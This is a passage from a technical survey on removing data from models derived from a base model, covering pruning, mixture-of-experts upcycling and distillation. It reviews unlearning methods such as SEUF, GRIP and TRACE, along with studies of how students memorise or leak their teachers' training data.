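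Results for language models are similar. *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested four unlearning methods at 50% unstructured sparsity. Negative preference optimization reduced the unpruned Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64% to 27%. With half the weights pruned, accuracy after unlearning was 35%, and general knowledge was also worse, at 38% compared with 44% for the unpruned model. The paper's own method concentrates updates on the surviving weights that matter most to the forget set and enlarges those updates to compensate for the missing weights. It recovered part of the loss, with accuracy of 31% on hazardous biology and 42% on general knowledge.

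Wang and colleagues also give a single example of a Llama-3.1-8B model that had unlearned a fictitious author's name but gave it correctly again after pruning. Their broader results on fictitious authors are less clear than they suggest. With negative preference optimization and the largest forget set, pruning raised the "memorisation" score from 0.74 to 0.79, which they interpret as retained knowledge. But the original model scores 0.06 on this measure and the retrained one 0.72, so a higher score should mean more forgetting. The model's usefulness fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

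Research in this area mainly uses structured pruning of language models as a way to unlearn. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) removed the neurons most important to computer code relative to other text. In the largest OPT model they tested, reducing performance on code by about 80% also reduced performance on general text by 20%. LLM-Eraser, a 2025 method described by Tai and colleagues, also uses the forget set to choose which weights of a language model to prune. Neither study deletes data from a base model and then checks a structurally pruned copy made before the deletion, so the next step is an inference.

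### Cutting a weight difference down to the surviving neurons

Suppose a developer prunes a layer with four hidden neurons and keeps a list of the neurons that remain. Fact A activates neurons 2 and 4, and fact B activates neurons 1 and 3. The output weights are (0.6, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9), so the output is 1 for either fact. Pruning removes neuron 2, which has the smallest weight, and leaves (0.6, 0.4, 0.9).

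Unlearning A in the base sets the second and fourth weights to zero, a difference of (0, −0.1, 0, −0.9). The pruned model needs entries 1, 3 and 4 of this difference.

| Pruned model | Output weights | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | (0.6, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Plus entries 1, 3 and 4 of the difference | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Plus the first three entries | (0.6, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

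The correct cut removes A and keeps B. Cropping the difference to its first three entries also gives the right shape, but it leaves A in place and damages B.

The same holds for a full layer with input weights W, biases b and output weights V. Let S be the matrix that selects the surviving neurons. The pruned layer has parameters SW, Sb and VSᵀ, and the differences to add are SΔW, SΔb and ΔVSᵀ. Since SW + SΔW = S(W + ΔW), the result is exactly what the developer would get by pruning the unlearned base with the same list. For unstructured pruning, multiplying the difference by the mask has the same effect. In both cases, the list or mask is unchanged, so it keeps any influence from the forget set.

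The equality holds only until the recovery training that usually follows pruning, which changes the weights from SW to SW + R. Adding the cut-down difference SΔW then gives S(W + ΔW) + R, which still contains whatever R restored about the forget set. The developer wants S(W + ΔW) + R′, where R′ is the change that the same recovery training would have made if it had started from the unlearned model, with the forget set removed from its data and from its teacher's knowledge.

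In the example, recovery training might bring the output for A back to 1 by making neuron 3 respond to A at a quarter of full strength, which adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Applying the base's weight difference still removes the 0.9 from neuron 4, but the new 0.1 remains because neuron 3 had no role in A when the developer computed the difference.

### Pipelines that prune and then distil

Recovery training often does far more than this small repair. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) calls structured pruning followed by distillation the standard way to make a small language model from a large one. In *ShortOPD* (2026), models that had lost width, or both width and layers, scored 16 to 20 on text generation after pruning and 51 to 59 after distillation. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, where Qwen3-32B was cut to about a tenth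 of its size. Before distillation, the pruned model had a perplexity of 15,300, which is about as good as guessing at random among 15,300 options. Most of what such a model can do after distillation must come from R.

*Ministral 3* (2026) documents a full pipeline. Its developers started with the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 and made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters in turn:

1. They removed the layers that changed the size of the activations least favourably, ranking each by the ratio of its output to its input.
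2. They narrowed the hidden dimension with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. One rotation matrix, applied across the whole network, keeps only those directions.
3. They kept the feed-forward neurons with the largest average activations.
4. They trained the result to match the output probabilities of Mistral Small 3.1, then pruned it again to start the next model.

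A list of which parts survived pruning is not enough here, because the second step mixes the old dimensions together rather than keeping some and dropping others. The developer would also have to save each rotation matrix and apply it to the weight difference. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that means following the difference through three rounds of pruning, each followed by distillation. The family's models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, so there is little reason to expect the old difference to fit. The vision encoder is an exception because the developers copied it from Mistral Small 3.1 and kept it frozen through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. A change to the base's encoder should therefore carry over exactly if later training also left it frozen.

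Regenerating the family would mean unlearning the data in Mistral Small 3.1 and repeating the whole sequence, beginning with the 14-billion-parameter model because the smaller ones start from it. The instruction-following versions would need separate attention because they also learned from the outputs of another model, Mistral Medium 3. If that model had trained on the forget set, its outputs could reintroduce the deleted data (a later section covers what a student can learn this way). *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar complication within a single pipeline. Its developers made a half-size model by pruning and distillation, then used both that model and the original as teachers for the final one, so unlearning the data only in the original would leave the half-size teacher unchanged.

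## Mixture-of-experts models built from a dense base

Pruning removes some of the base model's weights, whereas upcycling copies its feed-forward weights into several experts. A fact that the dense model stored in one feed-forward layer may end up in 8 or 32 experts, and a deletion has to remove it from every expert that still holds it.

### Copying the dense layers

Komatsuzaki and colleagues usually converted half of a model's feed-forward layers, giving each converted layer 32 experts. In the most common design, the new router scores every expert for each token (a word or part of a word), sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and combines their outputs in proportion to those scores. The converted model is worse than the dense one at first, and the drop grows with the number of experts, but continued training makes up for it. For this training, Komatsuzaki and colleagues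 used 20% to 100% of the computation originally used to train the dense model.

*Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* identifies one cause of the initial drop. Identical experts reproduce the dense layer's output only if the router's weights for the chosen experts add up to 1. In many routers they add up to less, which shrinks the output. The experts' weights still match the dense layer's, so the base's weight difference ΔW fits every copy of the dense layer's matrix W until training resumes.

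Many recipes make the experts smaller than the dense layer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a widely used training library that has this feature built in. The library cuts the feed-forward layer into slices along its hidden units and duplicates the slices. Each expert then matches one slice of W and needs the same slice of ΔW.

Any rescaling that the developer applied to the weights must also be applied to the difference. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* gives an example with 64 experts (eight copies of each of eight slices) that uses eight experts per token. The router would shrink the layer's output by a factor of 64, so the method multiplies both weight matrices in every expert by 4, which enlarges the output by 4³ = 64 with the activation function used there. The slice of ΔW would also have to be multiplied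 by 4.

### Redrawing part of each expert

Experts that start out identical may not specialise. When Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, examined a model made by plain copying, they found that under one common training setting its routers always chose the same two experts and made little or no use of most others. Their remedy is to randomise part of each copy before training:

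1. Copy the dense feed-forward layer into every expert.
2. For each expert, pick a random set S containing a fraction *r* of the hidden units.
3. Replace all weights into and out of those units with random values that have the same mean and spread as the weights they replace.
4. Train the whole model as usual.

After step 3, an expert's weights are

W̃ = I_S ⊙ R + (1 − I_S) ⊙ W

where I_S is 1 for weights belonging to the units in S and 0 elsewhere, R holds the random values, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Redrawing half the units (*r* = 0.5) worked best. Nakamura and colleagues turned a 1.5-billion-parameter dense model into a mixture of eight experts and trained it on 500 billion tokens. It averaged 40.3 over 12 tasks, compared with 37.4 for plain copying and 34.5 for a mixture trained from scratch. *Marco-MoE* (2026) combines this method with slicing.

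A weight difference can still be applied to such an expert before training resumes. Replacing W with W + ΔW in the formula adds (1 − I_S) ⊙ ΔW, so the difference is needed only for the units the expert kept. The random part would hardly change, because it depends on the base only through a mean and a spread. The developer would need a record of S for every expert in every layer.

Drop-Upcycling redraws a random half of the units in each expert, but this does not delete what the units stored, because the chance that a given unit is redrawn in all eight experts is 1 in 256. It also copies the attention layers in full, and they may hold some information from the deleted data.

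### How continued training breaks the match

The 2-billion-parameter model from the first section performed better after 110 billion tokens when trained at the high learning rate that made its experts drift. This gives developers a reason to choose the setting that moves the weights furthest.

For that experiment, the developers reused data that the dense model had already seen. If such data include the forget set, the experts learn from it again, and a difference computed on the dense model does not remove this second round of learning. It also does not remove what the router learned, because the router did not exist in the dense model and was trained entirely during this stage.

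*MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) describes a design that avoids the drift. Each expert is a mask that switches off some of the dense feed-forward weights. Training adjusts only the masks and the router, and never changes the weights themselves. An expert with mask M has the weights W ⊙ M, so adding ΔW once to the shared W updates every expert, even after training. But the masks and router would keep any influence the forget set had on them, as pruning masks do. The experiments cover vision-language tasks, with dense models of up to 31 billion parameters, and do not include unlearning.

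For other designs, a developer could upcycle the unlearned base and repeat the continued training. That training used 500 billion tokens in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments and a trillion for the largest model in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*. Running an unlearning objective on the converted model takes far less computation, but the router makes the result harder to trust.

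### How unlearning can change the router instead of the experts

Suppose expert 1 outputs 1 for facts A and B, expert 2 outputs 0 for both, and the router sends both facts to expert 1. A developer wants the output for A to be 0. The table shows two changes that achieve this.

| Change | Expert used for A | Output for A | Output for A when forced through expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
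| Remove A from expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Send A to expert 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An unlearning objective computed only from the output cannot distinguish the last two rows. After the router change, expert 1 still holds A, and anyone with the weights can route queries about A back to it. If the router receives similar activations for A and B, the change may also send queries about B to expert 2, and the model loses a fact it should have kept.

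Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed this shift in language models in *SEUF*. They used WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, and measured general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. As unlearning went on, the experts chosen for forget text overlapped less and less with those chosen before unlearning. The objective then began altering experts that had little to do with the forget set, which Zhuang and colleagues consider the main reason for the loss of general ability.

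One experiment applied gradient ascent to the routers alone. In Qwen1.5-MoE, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 42% to 25%, the level expected from guessing. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 60% to 30%, so much of the loss was general damage rather than selective forgetting. Because the experts were unchanged, they still held everything they had learned, which the 25% score did not reveal.

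Freezing the routers did not solve the problem. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts, MMLU accuracy fell to 32%. Routing depends on the activations each router receives, and editing an expert in one layer changes the activations that reach every later router.

In a newly upcycled model made by plain copying, every expert would hold the same knowledge, so rerouting could not hide any of it. Rerouting could begin to hide knowledge only as training makes the experts differ. This is an inference, since none of the unlearning experiments used a newly upcycled model.

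### SEUF: one expert and an anchored router

SEUF (Selected Expert Unlearning Framework) restricts unlearning to the expert that forget text uses most. It first runs a sample of forget text through the model and gives each expert an affinity score:

sᵢ = the average over forget sequences of the average over tokens of gᵢ,ₜ

Here gᵢ,ₜ is the weight that the router gives expert *i* for token *t*, or zero if it does not choose that expert. SEUF picks the expert with the highest score in the whole model and freezes everything except that expert and its router. It then minimises

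forget loss + λ × retain loss + α × ‖g − a‖²

The last term, the anchor loss, penalises the router for sending forget text to experts other than the chosen one. The vector g holds the router's weights for all experts in the layer, and a is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the rest. The forget loss can come from any existing unlearning method. Zhuang and colleagues tried gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set), negative preference optimization and representation misdirection.

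Besides WMDP, they used RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people. The forget set was Wikipedia text on 100 of them. The original Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.42 for overlap with the correct answers. Gradient ascent reduced this to 0.01 with or without SEUF, but MMLU accuracy was 57% with SEUF and 48% without it.

The anchor seems to contribute little. Removing it in a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, another mixture-of-experts model, left the forget score at zero and lowered MMLU accuracy only from 54.9% to 54.4%. Most of the benefit in that test must have come from changing only about 0.06% of the weights.

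The choice of expert matters less consistently than the method's rationale implies. With representation misdirection on Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP accuracy was 35% after editing a random expert and 25% after editing the chosen one. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the random expert gave 27% and the chosen one 29%. If editing a random expert lowers the score as much, a low score is weak evidence that the edit reached the stored knowledge. Zhuang and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten answers with optimised attack prompts, and the forget score stayed at 0.01, but such prompts work through the model's normal routing.

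Restricting the edit to one expert, as SEUF does, is especially risky in an upcycled model. If the dense model was trained on the forget set, several experts may have inherited what it learned, and SEUF would edit only one of them.

### GRIP: limits on how the router can change

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, let every expert change but limit changes to the router. Their method, Geometric Routing Invariance Preservation, works with any unlearning objective. Let Θⱼ be the router weights for expert *j*, so that the expert's score for an activation x is Θⱼ · x. For every retain activation x, an update ΔΘⱼ must satisfy one of two conditions:

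- if the router originally chose expert *j* for x, then ΔΘⱼ · x = 0;
- otherwise, ΔΘⱼ · x ≤ τ, where τ is the gap between expert *j*'s score and the lowest score among the chosen experts.

The chosen experts therefore keep their scores, and the other experts' scores cannot rise enough to displace them. If the two chosen experts score 5 and 4 and a third scores 3, the third's score can rise by less than 1. The simpler requirement that every score stay fixed left WMDP accuracy at 38%, compared with 24% under these looser conditions.

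GRIP enforces the first condition by projecting each proposed router update to remove any part that would change the scores of chosen experts on retain text. For the second, it samples retain activations and corrects the update wherever it finds a violation. GRIP checks only the current batch because checking the entire retain set at each step would take too long. The activations also drift as earlier layers change, which makes preservation approximate.

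A second version lets unlearning run without limits and repairs each router afterwards. If X holds the retain activations before unlearning and X̃ those after it, the repaired router is

Θ_new = Θ X X̃†

where † denotes a regularised pseudo-inverse. This is the router that comes closest to giving the original scores on the changed activations. The first version makes unlearning take 71% longer and the second 21% longer.

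Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Besides WMDP, they used the news part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text. With an objective that keeps predictions on retain text close to the original ones, the model scored 21.3 on questions about retained articles after unlearning without GRIP. The first version of GRIP raised this to 42.7, close to the 44.6 of a dense model unlearned in an earlier study. With gradient difference, it raised the score only from 4.3 to 11.4.

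Routing stability is the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change. With representation misdirection, GRIP raised it from 0.43 to 0.96. But it was measured only on retain text, so it cannot show whether unlearning rerouted the forget text.

A test called *expert forcing* gives more direct evidence. It takes forget questions whose routing changed and sends them through the experts the original model used.

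| Method | WMDP accuracy, normal routing | WMDP accuracy, original experts forced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain unlearning | 26% | 37% |
| SEUF | 25% | 33% |
| GRIP, first version | 24% | 27% |

So the original experts retained some knowledge that normal testing did not reveal, and GRIP left less of it than the alternatives. Most of the improvement required changing all the experts. When Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept GRIP's router limits but edited only one expert, forcing raised accuracy by 7 percentage points rather than 3. This supports the concern about editing a single expert but does not show how many copies an upcycled model holds.

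### Routing-aware expert calibration

Retain data may also fail to reach the experts that need protection. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show why by splitting the gradient of a standard unlearning objective among the experts. For each expert, it is

−p_f · ḡ_f + λ · p_r · ḡ_r

where p_f and p_r are the fractions of forget and retain tokens that reach the expert, and ḡ_f and ḡ_r are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose 40% of forget tokens but only 2% of retain tokens reach an expert. With λ = 1, the forget gradient then has 20 times the weight of the retain gradient. Raising λ to 20 would balance this expert but put far too much weight on retain data in others.

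Their method, TRACE (Targeted Routing-Aware Calibration of Experts), has two parts. It first selects experts with unusually high p_f and freezes the rest of the model. The cut-off is the upper quartile of p_f plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, a common rule for finding outliers. It then gives each retain token *i* a weight αᵢ of at least 1 by minimising

‖Mᵀα / N_r − p_f‖² + γ ‖α − 1‖²

M records which retain tokens reach which selected experts, N_r is the number of retain tokens, and p_f here lists the forget fractions of the selected experts. The first term favours weights that make retain data count as much as forget data in each selected expert, and the second term keeps the weights near 1. The model then trains on the forget loss and the weighted retain loss.

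In the example above, with 100 retain tokens of which two reach the expert, balancing the fractions would require a weight of 20 on each of those two. The published formula is instead minimized at a weight of about 1.04 when γ = 0.1, the smallest value that Xie and colleagues tested. Tokens that reach many selected experts would get more weight, but larger batches would shrink the effect. Either their code scales the two terms differently, or the reweighting is much weaker than described.

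In their tests, the benefit of reweighting varied. On WMDP with Qwen1.5-MoE, plain gradient difference left MMLU accuracy at 23%. Selecting experts raised it to 57%, and reweighting added one more point. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, reweighting raised the score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 66.0.

The full method also reduced the score on forgotten knowledge in that test to 10.7, from 45.8 for the original model and 36.5 after plain gradient difference. But Xie and colleagues trained TRACE for two passes over the data and the plain method for only one, and used a learning rate five times higher for TRACE. Some of the extra forgetting may be due to the additional training.

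A better choice of retain data may work as well as reweighting. Gradient difference performed about as well as TRACE on WMDP when the retain set came from biology and cybersecurity instead of general Wikipedia text. The model routed those retain texts more like the forget set, so they protected more of the experts that unlearning was changing.

### Which tested models came from a dense base

Only one model in these comparisons, Qwen1.5-MoE, is clearly upcycled. Zhuang and colleagues describe it as built from a dense model and DeepSeek-V2-Lite as trained from scratch. Neither GRIP's paper nor TRACE's states how Qwen3-30B-A3B was initialized. The table compares each method with plain unlearning under the same objective on WMDP, and for GRIP it uses the first version.

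| Model | Upcycled? | Method and objective | Forget accuracy, plain → method | MMLU accuracy, plain → method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | SEUF, representation misdirection | 26% → 25% | 36% → 54% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | GRIP, representation misdirection | 28% → 25% | 38% → 61% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Yes | TRACE, gradient difference | 26% → 27% | 23% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | SEUF, representation misdirection | 25% → 29% | 45% → 54% |
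| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | No | TRACE, gradient difference | 31% → 26% | 37% → 55% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Not stated | GRIP, representation misdirection | 26% → 24% | 35% → 65% |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because the evaluations differed. Xie and colleagues averaged scores on biology and cybersecurity questions, while the others used only cybersecurity questions. The MMLU procedures also differ. GRIP's 61% on Qwen1.5-MoE is higher than the 60% that Zhuang and colleagues measured before any unlearning, and Zhu, Wei and colleagues do not report the original model's score under their procedure.

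Zhuang and colleagues also tested Mixtral, which *OLMoE* lists as reportedly upcycled. SEUF lowered its WMDP accuracy from 52% to 26% and its MMLU accuracy from 69% to 64%. They lacked the computing resources to run plain unlearning on all of Mixtral's weights, so there is no baseline for comparison.

The results for Qwen1.5-MoE support only the conclusion that rerunning an unlearning objective on an upcycled model can bring hazardous-knowledge scores close to guessing while preserving much more general ability than plain unlearning. DeepSeek-V2-Lite shows similar gains, so the difficulty with routers is not specific to upcycling. None of the three studies deleted data from a dense base and then examined its upcycled descendant.

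The studies also do not establish whether an upcycled model keeps spare copies of deleted knowledge. Zhu, Wei and colleagues ran the forcing test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and only through the experts that the original model had used. In an upcycled model, the test would also need to send forget text through the other experts, including any that the router seldom chooses, which may have changed least since the developer copied them from the dense layer. None of the studies includes a relearning test.

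The router raises a further problem if the standard is a retrained reference, because the forget set helped to train it. A model trained without that set might route even retain text differently. GRIP deliberately preserves the original routing. Zhu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the forget set had little influence on the router. On MUSE, they compared membership-inference results with those of a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, using a score in which 0 means no difference. Plain representation misdirection scored −41.3 and GRIP −42.8, so preserving the routes brought the model no closer to that reference.

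A single person's erasure request might also provide only a few hundred tokens, much less text than these methods normally use. SEUF and TRACE choose experts by observing which ones the router sends the forget text to. Zhuang and colleagues found that a sample of 100,000 tokens gave nearly the same choices as the full forget set, but Xie and colleagues warn that a small forget set can make the routing statistics noisy.

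## What a distilled student takes from its teacher's training data

If a student is trained from random weights, any information it contains from the forget set must have come from the teacher's outputs or the student's own training data. The student may contain no such information, in which case no deletion is needed.

Whether a student holds its teacher's training data depends partly on what counts as holding it. Suppose the teacher was trained on a document that contains someone's address. The student might reproduce the address word for word. Or it might only behave slightly differently from a student whose teacher wasn't trained on the document, which could let an attacker infer that the document was in the training data without recovering the address. Students can also pick up a teacher's skills and preferences from unrelated text. Evidence that a student inherits one of these things,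 such as a preference, is weak evidence that it inherits another, such as a memorised record.

### Word-for-word memorisation

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained three models on the same million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The teacher was Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. The student was Pythia 1.4B, trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token in each passage. The baseline was another copy of Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned on the passages without a teacher. A passage counted as memorised if a model produced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. The table gives the share of passages memorised, including results for other datasets and model families.

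| Models and data | Teacher | Baseline | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, FineWeb | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Pythia, Wikitext | 1.75% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, Nemotron (synthetic text) | 0.05% | 0.0091% | 0.0012% |
| OLMo-2, FineWeb | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3, FineWeb | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

The student always memorised less than the baseline. But it was trained on every passage during distillation, so these rates do not show how much it learned from the teacher. To estimate that, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 FineWeb passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the baseline had not. The student had memorised 18 of them. It memorised 706 passages in total, and both the teacher and the baseline had also memorised 676 of those. These were mostly easily compressed text, which a model of this size tends to memorise with or without a teacher.

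Borkar and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards a model only for the actual next token, which pushes the baseline to assign high probability even to text it can't predict well. The student is trained to match the teacher's whole set of probabilities. When it lacks the capacity to do so, it can produce a flatter distribution, and then it no longer reproduces the passage.

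A second student trained on text the teacher had written instead of on the teacher's probabilities. Developers have to do this when they can get only text from the teacher. The teacher received the first 50 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 206. This student also memorised 0.07% of the passages, but 50 of them were ones that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the first student, which the paper reports as a 2.7-fold increase. This is probably because a teacher that has memorised a passage may reproduce it as the continuation, and the passage then becomes training data for the student. A developer who removes a document from the distillation set but keeps its opening lines as a prompt could therefore put the document back.

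In another experiment, which comes close to a deletion, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 memorised passages from the distillation set, left the teacher unchanged, and trained a new student. It memorised four passages, all new. This count appears to cover the removed passages too, since the paper calls it the overall number. If so, a student rarely reproduces a passage word for word when that passage was left out of its distillation set, even if its teacher can.

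They also trained a classifier to predict, before distillation, which passages a student would memorise. Using only the teacher's perplexity and how well the text compresses, it found every memorised passage in the test data, and 99.4% of the passages it flagged had been memorised. However, a quarter of the test passages were memorised, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the full dataset. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier would flag about 2,000 passages there that were not memorised, along with the 706 that were. Removing all of them would still shrink a dataset of a million by only about 0.3%.

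### Machine translation, where students memorised more

Dankers and Raunak (2025) reported a less reassuring result in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained large teacher models on five language pairs, with 12 to 48 million sentence pairs each. They then trained smaller students on the same source sentences paired with the teacher's translations, and baselines of the same size as the students on the original translations.

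The students reproduced the original translations word for word 3.4% more often than the baselines did. This is surprising, because the students saw only the original translations that their teachers had reproduced, which were 18.4% of the total on average. Dankers and Raunak also measured *extractive memorisation*, in which a model gives the complete translation after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence. Given the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago national team" without the ending that names the sport, one student still answered "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that a model reproduced word for word, the share memorised in this way was 57% higher for students than for baselines. The 3.4% and 57% figures are relative increases. The students still memorised less than their teachers.

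Training on generated text can't fully explain the difference from Borkar and colleagues' results, since their student trained on generated text also memorised much less than its baseline. The translation models also had a different architecture and started from random weights, and the studies defined memorisation differently. Dankers and Raunak found that students copied very little from examples where the teacher had low confidence. A teacher's confidence in a record may therefore indicate how likely a student is to memorise it, though a translation model's confidence is not the same as a chatbot's confidence about an address.

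Neither study compares its students with a reference model retrained without the records in question. The baselines were trained directly on those records, so a student that memorises less than the baseline may still have memorised information it should not retain.

### Detecting records the student never read

Some researchers have kept the teacher's records out of the student's training data entirely. In the earliest of these studies, *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested the belief that distillation protects privacy because the private data reaches the student only through the teacher. They removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, then gave 30,000 images to the teacher and 14,725 others to the student.

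In one membership-inference attack, the attacker trains many teachers, half with a given image and half without it, and distils a student from each. The attacker then checks which group of students the target student resembles in how confidently it classifies the image. On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but for the least protected 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, distillation lowered its accuracy by less than 8 percentage points. The average can therefore understate the risk to a person who asked for deletion.

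In a variation of the attack, Jagielski and colleagues tried to determine whether a picture of a red parrot had been in the teacher's training set, using only predictions on ten other pictures. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten pictures showed birds. Most of the others showed objects of a similar red, a color the model had learned from the parrot to associate slightly with birds. The attack became stronger when the researchers put the near-duplicates back, so a developer who deletes a record should also search the distillation set for close copies of it.

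Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues extended this to language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They divided 11,000 instructions and answers equally between teacher and student, and tested six distillation methods on GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models. They report AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen record that was not used in training, so 0.5 means guessing. One of the stronger attacks scored between 0.64 and 0.83 on the students, depending on the distillation method, while the best attacks on the teachers exceeded 0.9. Smaller students leaked less. Among students of the GPT-2 teacher, the average AUC over all methods and attacks was 0.61 for the largest and 0.58 for the smallest.

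These attacks are much weaker when the attacker must avoid false alarms. With false alarms limited to 1%, they identified on average about 1.6% of the teacher's training records from the GPT-2 students. This shows some leakage overall, but an attacker could rarely say with confidence that a particular person's record was in the data.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for copied text and found that the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher did for 11.35% of the records they compared. Copying was highest in classification and in questions whose answer is in the accompanying text, where a model can often work out the answer without having seen the record. This may explain the apparent conflict with Borkar and colleagues' experiment, which found almost no inherited passages. Membership inference did worst on these same tasks, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues didn't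 test a student whose teacher hadn't trained on the records, so their results can't separate copying from a correct answer.

Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) report in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* that attacks were about equally accurate on teachers and students overall, but that the actual training records were less well protected in students.

A newer form of distillation leaks in a less obvious way. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for them. The teacher may also receive a reference answer that the student never sees, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, tested 15 students trained in this way on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Their attack, Leaky, works as follows:

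1. Train eight reference models without the record.
2. Have the target student write several new answers to the record's question.
3. For each token in those answers, subtract the highest log-probability that any reference model gives it from the student's own.
4. Average these gaps, giving full weight to positive gaps and little weight to negative ones.

Leaky had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student. On one mathematics student model, Leaky had an AUC of 0.916, while the usual test, which measures how well the model predicts the reference answer, had 0.516, barely above guessing. A developer who ran only the usual test would have concluded that the student had taken nothing from its teacher's training data.

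The student trained on each member's question, while the non-members contributed neither a question nor an answer. The attack may therefore partly detect the questions, so the result does not prove that the confidential answers leaked. Lu and colleagues made the attack no better than guessing by limiting each record's effect on training and adding random noise, but the students then barely improved on medical questions and programming.

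### How retained examples can reveal a removed one

Leaving a record out of the distillation set may not keep it from the student, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a teacher gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score 2x₁ − x₂ and answers "yes" when the score is positive. It has memorised three records: (1, 0) scores 2, (0, 1) scores −1, and (1, 3) scores −1. The developer leaves (1, 3) out of the distillation set and trains a student on the other two.

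If the student receives only the teacher's yes-or-no answers for the two retained records, it can't determine the teacher's answer for the removed record, (1, 3). The weights (2, −1) and (4, −1) both fit the retained answers, but they give (1, 3) opposite answers, with scores of −1 and 1. If the student receives the teacher's scores for the retained records, only (2, −1) fits, so the student learns the teacher's exact weights and can compute its answer for the removed record.

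*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) analyses this effect for larger models. The labels are random, so a model can only memorise them. A linear teacher with *d* weights can memorise about 2*d* random yes-or-no labels. A student that receives the teacher's scores needs only *d* of those records to recover all the weights by solving a system of linear equations. With *d* = 1,600, the teacher can memorise about 3,100 records, and a student given the scores for 1,600 can recover the labels for the other 1,500.

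In another experiment, with GPT-2, the teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1 to 1,000. Students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for part of this set and then tested on the rest.

| Share of the teacher's records given to the student | Accuracy on the remaining records |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give about 0.1%. The result is the strongest evidence that a student can learn an individual record it was never trained on, but the conditions were very favourable. Teacher and student had the same architecture and both started from pre-trained GPT-2, and the student received probabilities for all 1,000 labels on many records of the same kind. In the test, the student was also given the number sequence and had to produce only its label. The comparable risk for personal data is that someone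 who already has a name could obtain a fact attached to it. Behrens and Zdeborová did not test natural text.

In ordinary text, the leak could come from sentences that resemble the deleted ones. Suppose a teacher has learned that a woman lives in Leeds and works in York. The developer removes every sentence about her home but keeps "Her office is in York". When predicting the last word of that sentence, the teacher may still give Leeds a noticeable probability, and a student that matches it learns to connect her with Leeds. In an online discussion, researchers who combine unlearning with distillation used this kind of leak to explain why, in a preliminary experiment on simple stories, the student still performed well on the forget data after they had removed it from the distillation set. Removal worked in another experiment, where the forget data and retained data appeared in very different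 contexts. They gave no figures for either experiment.

If context is what matters, a record about one person is a difficult case, because the retained data may include other sentences about the same person. The four-passage result does not contradict this, because it concerns only exact copies of 50 tokens. A student that cannot reproduce the record exactly could still name Leeds when asked where the woman lives.

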